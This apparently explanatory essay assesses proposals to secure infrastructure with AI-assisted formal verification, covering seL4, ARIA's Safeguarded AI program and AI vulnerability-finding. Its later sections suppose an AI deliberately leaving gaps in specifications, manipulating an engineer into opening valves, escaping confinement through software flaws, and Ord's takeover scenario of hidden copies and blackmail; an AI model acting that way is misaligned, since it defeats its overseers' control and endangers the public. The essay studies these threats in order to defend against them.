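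This objection is much weaker for seL4 than for most software. People spent years refining its specification and its statements of integrity and confidentiality, and have already proved those two properties for several processors. If an AI system proved the same theorems for the Intel version, reviewers would have relatively little new to read, mainly the parts specific to that processor. The MCS version would need more care, since its capabilities also govern processor time, which the old statements don't cover. In either case, a designer would still have to decide which components may communicate, and no proof can correct a policy that lets the driver write to the key store's log.

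## Proposals to secure infrastructure before superintelligence

Cheaper proofs have led several people and organizations to propose something much bigger than verifying one kernel. They want to secure the software behind power grids, hospitals, banks and AI companies before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, argue that mathematical verification must become a national mission. The proposals differ a lot in detail, but most of them rely on the same four premises:

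1. Capable AI will find and exploit whatever flaws software has.
2. Proofs can remove whole classes of flaws, whereas most defenses only make attacks more expensive.
3. AI makes proofs cheap.
4. There is enough time to put the verified systems into use.

The first three are mostly technical. The fourth, which is the easiest to doubt, depends on hospital budgets, safety regulators and the age of equipment in water plants.

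### Growing secure systems inside insecure ones

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose replacing today's software gradually, because they don't expect anyone to replace it all at once, even if humanity's survival depends on it. In what they call a "genetic takeover", a term borrowed from biology, a secure system grows inside the old one and competes with it until people can do without the old one. Personal computers first complemented mainframes and later mostly displaced them in the same way. The three also compare their plan to earthquake codes that require owners to strengthen a building when they are already renovating it.

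The first step is to confine old software, for example by running Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. New software then follows the principle of least authority at every level, from whole machines down to small components. The authors illustrate the benefit with a fractal. If restricting access removes one ninth of the risk at each level, the share that remains after *n* levels is

(8/9)ⁿ.

Five levels leave 55% of the risk and twenty leave 9%. These proportions are invented to illustrate the idea, and the paper admits that even its best case falls short of that idea. Old software put in a box still follows its old rules inside, so the process stops at the box.

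This plan relies more on companies and customers than on governments, and it sets no dates. It attributes companies' slowness to attackers' preference for big targets, which lets a startup neglect security and spend its money on features. By the time the startup is big enough to attract attacks, it can afford to manage its insecurity without fixing it. The plan treats blockchains as a hopeful exception, because thieves attack them from the start and the insecure ones fail early.

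Secure systems have to be well on their way to replacing insecure ones before severe attacks become common. Ransomware might help, since it harms victims one at a time and gives them a reason to switch, but only if they can buy something secure. According to the paper, panic after a big attack would probably lead instead to more spending on familiar methods that don't work.

### Provably safe machines

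In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI, and the machines it could misuse, should operate only if they provably meet requirements set by people. A computer would run only programs that came with a proof that they meet those requirements. Checking the proof would be quick, even if only a superintelligence could have found it.

The plan also covers hardware. An AI chip might work only while it has a valid authorization, and a DNA synthesizer might block dangerous sequences. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys and stop working. Chipmakers and equipment makers would have to build in these safeguards, and an AI developer could avoid them by buying from a manufacturer that didn't.

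Omohundro defended the approach in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of such plans. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and thinks people should solve the problems now, before they become critical. He also concedes that the transition "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

Omohundro's central point is that designers should build systems whose safety they can verify. This is a good answer to the common objection that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it ever stops. Designers don't need such a procedure, because they can choose programs that are easy to reason about, as seL4's developers did when they avoided awkward features of C.

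Formal verification helps less with the DNA synthesizer. A proof could show that the machine refuses every sequence on a list, but biologists would still have to know which sequences belong on it.

### Atlas Computing and critical infrastructure

*The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, which appears to date from 2024, is the nonprofit Atlas Computing's plan to protect critical infrastructure such as power plants, pacemakers and routers. It predicts that AI could make formal verification widespread in "years not decades" but gives no more specific schedule.

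Atlas wants AI tools that turn plain-language requirements into specifications, help people find gaps in them, write programs that meet them, and prove that the programs do. If a program's dependencies changed, the tools could generate a new version of the program from the old specification. Atlas mainly wants to bring together the people who would build and use such tools. It plans to study what users need, help researchers start companies, explain the field to policymakers and encourage students to enter it.

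Atlas hoped that AI developers would turn from improving general-purpose language models to new designs that produce verified output. That part of the plan is now dated, because general-purpose models can now write the proofs themselves. Atlas also overstates its evidence when it says the HACMS red team had physical access to the aircraft, which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards's account of the program rules out.

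### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with public money, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program. The program's aim has changed since it began in 2024. It was originally meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

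In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis written in May 2026, program director Ammann writes that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for AI-written proofs. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program ends in late 2027.

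The cybersecurity funding call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), provides £20 million for three to six teams that build and verify software and one independent team that attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the teams build and verify for six weeks, the attackers get one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the building and verification throughout. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, which leaves time for about seven cycles.

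ARIA is especially interested in four kinds of software:

- Components that operators can add to old infrastructure without redesigning it, such as gateways and remote-access systems.
- Operating systems, browsers, compilers and other software that many programs depend on.
- The software that runs AI models for their users.
- Proof checkers, since AI systems might exploit bugs in them.

One of ARIA's example projects would use capabilities to confine AI agents. Each agent would run in its own compartment, with tokens only for the tools, files and network connections it needs. The designers would assume that an attacker might take over an agent, and prove that the compromised agent still couldn't exceed the authority it already held. ARIA mentions seL4 as a foundation, but a small, verified program to connect the kernel's capabilities to agents' tools is missing.

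In November, ARIA still planned to announce the program's funded teams in the coming months, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) already identifies one funded project, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are building verified software for serving language models. A flaw in such software could expose one customer's data to another when both use the same graphics processor.

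This is a test of an idea, since £20 million is too little to secure a country's infrastructure. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Nora Ammann hopes it will lead to an effort on the scale of the one against the millennium bug. Ammann admits that nobody knows the deadline this time. Engineers could also search for the millennium bug by looking for two-digit years, while most security flaws have no form that is so easy to recognize.

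### Compilers, kernels, chips and data centers

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving called for verifying compilers, kernels and chips. A proof about one of these can protect every program that depends on it. Most seL4 users still have to trust compilers and chips, among other things, without a proof.

DARPA's PROVERS program deals with the shortage of experts. It develops tools that help ordinary engineers design software that is easy to verify, and repair its proofs when the software changes. The tools are meant for builders of defense systems, and one of the program's teams works with seL4. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for this kind of software.

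RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes new data centers that would avoid old systems altogether. They would run AI models on hardware and software with as few features as possible, with formal methods covering the parts that need the most assurance. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology. Because they would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use.

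*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks verification ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents might attack the systems they run on, that people can't fully monitor these agents, and that proofs help even if they cover only the properties people can state formally.

### How good are AI attackers?

Duettmann and her co-authors thought AI was already capable enough for a coordinated attack on civilization's computers. They cited DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and exploited flaws without human help. The contest used a simplified operating system built for the event, so it was weak evidence about attacks on operating systems in everyday use.

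The evidence from 2026 is much better. According to ARIA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mythos also found flaws in Linux that give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Ammann describes a simple method in which a short script asked the model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that it worked, with some guidance from an expert.

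These reports warrant caution because most come from the company that sells the models and concern programs with public source code. Crashing a machine is also much less useful to an attacker than controlling it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

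*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay addressed to philanthropists, reports that its author tried to hack several targets with leading models in January and failed. More recently, the author used a model specialized for security on five verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in four of them. Such bugs can make a tool accept a false claim. One of the four was Rocq, the proof assistant used for Anthropic's no-crash proofs. This is one person's experience, and the targets were different each time, but it fits the larger pattern.

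The doubts about Mythos affect the timing more than the conclusion. If Mythos had been exactly on trend, the same abilities would have arrived about seven months later. For the first premise to hold, attackers only need to use AI to find some flaws before defenders fix them.

### Why not just fix the bugs?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists the cryptographer Matthew Green among those who expect AI to help defenders far more than attackers. Its author thinks they may eventually be right but are clearly wrong for now.

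Ammann supports finding and fixing bugs but considers it insufficient. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on machines that may have to keep running. Organizations already have a backlog of uninstalled fixes. Each fix also removes only one flaw, and defenders still don't know how many remain.

A simple calculation shows why having fewer bugs may not help much. Suppose a company has *n* programs exposed to attack, each has a flaw with probability *p*, and any one flaw is enough to get in. If the flaws are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

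1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 100 programs and a 5% chance of a flaw in each, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. Halving the chance of a flaw only reduces this to 92%, and a tenfold reduction still leaves 39%. With confinement, one flaw is no longer enough to get in. A proof can bring the chance of a flaw to zero for the kinds of flaws it covers, as long as its assumptions hold.

ARIA claims an advantage for defenders only in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. The term excludes attacks that trick people or exploit badly configured systems, corrupt suppliers or leaks through physical effects. ARIA attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber, and says the European Commission estimated the total cost at £5 trillion for 2020. Perfect proofs everywhere would therefore have saved £1.5–2 trillion and left at least £3 trillion. The real saving would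 have been smaller, because some attackers would have switched to other methods.

The second premise therefore holds for only a minority of the damage. ARIA also warns that a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in use, so it is paying people to attack the verified software.

### How much cheaper are proofs?

Verifying the 20 million lines of Linux that run in privileged mode would take more than 50,000 person-years at the rate of seL4's original proof, but about 1,750 at the rate of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's AI-assisted proof of xv6. A large company could afford the lower figure.

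This is too optimistic, because the effort usually grows faster than the size of the program, and the xv6 theorem is weaker than seL4's isolation theorems. But modest improvements in AI would make up for much of this. The third premise is already true for components the size of a small kernel and will likely become true for larger ones.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) found that machine checking makes AI-assisted development more productive. If that is right, companies might verify software to save money. The finding comes from one formal methods specialist who worked alone with a fleet of AI agents and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

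Proofs that take little effort to produce are useful only if people can trust them, and the soundness bugs show that the tools for checking proofs need work. People also want AI to help write the specifications, which is a harder problem because an AI system could deliberately leave a gap in one and exploit it later.

Ammann lists this among the program's open questions. How much AI can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and ARIA isn't sure whether to assume the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The plan works best if people finish the important specifications using AI systems less dangerous than the ones they want to defend against, so the work has a deadline even if proofs keep getting easier to produce.

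### Is there time?

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* explains why many industries are slow to defend themselves. Regulators control software updates for medical devices. Some companies fear lawsuits, and others must keep their products compatible with equipment from rivals that have no reason to cooperate. A factory that can't stop its machines may find it cheaper, for a while, to let attackers in than to install a fix.

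Incentives are weak too. According to the essay, makers of products such as industrial control systems and software for small banks and hospitals have little reason to secure them. Keles thinks the growing danger is making verification more economically valuable, which should help. But Duettmann and her co-authors observe that governments and industry reacted weakly even to SolarWinds, a 2020 attack that put corrupted software into the networks of about 30,000 organizations.

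Old software also lacks specifications, as Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois argued in his 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. Much of what people know about an old program is in emails, bug reports and the habits of its users. An AI system rewriting the program would lack information about which odd behaviors people rely on, and the operator might not know either.

There are also too few formal methods experts. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship, an online course of two to three months, and specialists based in companies and city governments. It argues that training must be worldwide because banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico face the same attacks. In a comment, Adam Chlipala, a professor who works on formal verification, suggests supporting university research groups. Chlipala would bet that individual American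 groups each train more people well for this work than all the AI safety fellowships combined. However, a doctorate takes years, and the essay predicts a crisis soon.

### Could AI replace the old systems?

Chlipala proposes a more radical answer to the problem of missing specifications. Suppose a nuclear plant needs new software for one process, but the engineers who understood the old software have retired, so reconstructing its requirements would be dangerous. Chlipala would have AI redesign the entire plant, because the requirement for the whole, to produce electricity safely, is simpler than the requirements for its parts. Mistakes in the specification of an internal part would then show up when the proof about the whole plant failed, much as the theorem about typing "echo hello world" tests the specifications inside xv6.

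Another commenter thinks people can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to specify. Nobody can write down everything Linux should do, but it is easy to say that no program in a sandbox may write to a file outside it. AI could then prove that a slightly modified Linux has this property.

These replies are persuasive for systems that consist only of software, but much weaker for physical equipment. People still have to license and build a nuclear plant, whoever designed it, and that takes years. Chlipala argues that an AI capable of destroying every company through its software could also write better software. That is probably true, but an attack can spread in minutes, while the better software has to be installed on machines that nobody has updated in a decade.

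ARIA's components for old infrastructure offer a compromise. Suppose a water company has a 20-year-old pump controller that executes every command it receives. The company puts a verified gateway on the controller's only network connection. The gateway passes on a command only if it has the right format, comes from an authorized operator and keeps the pressure within safe limits. Nobody has to formally specify or replace the controller. The gateway discards malformed commands, so an attacker on the internet can't use them to exploit the controller's bugs.

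AI could write and verify the gateway once for thousands of sites. At each site, though, someone has to find out the safe pressure limits, install the gateway and make sure no forgotten modem bypasses it. AI can help find the limits but can't do the other two tasks on its own. An attacker who stole an operator's credentials could still send any command within the limits.

So if superintelligence is only a few years away, the fourth premise is probably false for infrastructure as a whole. It is plausible for a few targets. Widely used open-source programs qualify because many of their users already install updates automatically. Gateways at the most important sites also qualify, as do the data centers that run advanced AI, which have new equipment and rich owners.

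### What would a boundary do against a superintelligence?

Suppose the water company uses a superintelligent AI agent to plan maintenance, and runs it in a verified compartment like those ARIA describes. The agent holds one capability to read the sensors and another to send email to the staff, but none for the valves. If the proofs' assumptions hold, no sequence of instructions lets the agent open a valve, however intelligent it is.

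It could still write to an engineer who is allowed to open valves, giving an invented but convincing reason to open them. The engineer would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. The policy graph can't show this because it covers programs, not the people who read their messages. Similarly, the proof in ARIA's example of a verified output system would guarantee that every message passes through the required checks, but not that the checks recognize manipulation.

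A manager tired of approving routine work might also make the attack unnecessary by giving the agent the valve capability. People acting for the agent might break into the building, or a superintelligence might attack the chip itself through effects that the proofs leave out.

Supporters of the proposals accept most of this. ARIA calls the other routes "real and consequential" and wants further layers of defense against them. It argues that closing the software route lets defenders concentrate on the others. The software route is also the easiest for an attacker, since infecting each extra victim with malware takes almost no effort and the victim may not notice. Persuasion takes time, and someone who isn't convinced may report it. An AI would still find persuasion harder than spreading malware, but the gap is smaller than for a human con artist because an AI can hold a great many conversations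 at once.

Duettmann argues that the worry about an AI talking its way out of confinement assumes it couldn't break out through a software flaw, and computers aren't nearly that secure. Closing the software route would at least force the AI to deal with people, who can refuse.

How much this achieves depends on what people want to prevent. A water company can protect its plant by securing that plant, whatever everyone else does. But Duettmann and her co-authors also want to prevent the kind of takeover the philosopher Toby Ord has described. In his scenario, an AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, and uses them to steal money and recruit or blackmail people. If the world had ten billion connected devices and 99% of them were perfectly secure, 100 million would still be vulnerable.

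Securing ordinary computers therefore protects their owners long before it leaves an AI with nowhere to hide. A boundary around the AI could do more to prevent a takeover, and only a limited number of companies would have to build it. This makes the software that runs AI models a better place to start than power grids or hospitals, but only if those companies also limit what they allow the AI to do, even though their customers are paying for agents that can do more.
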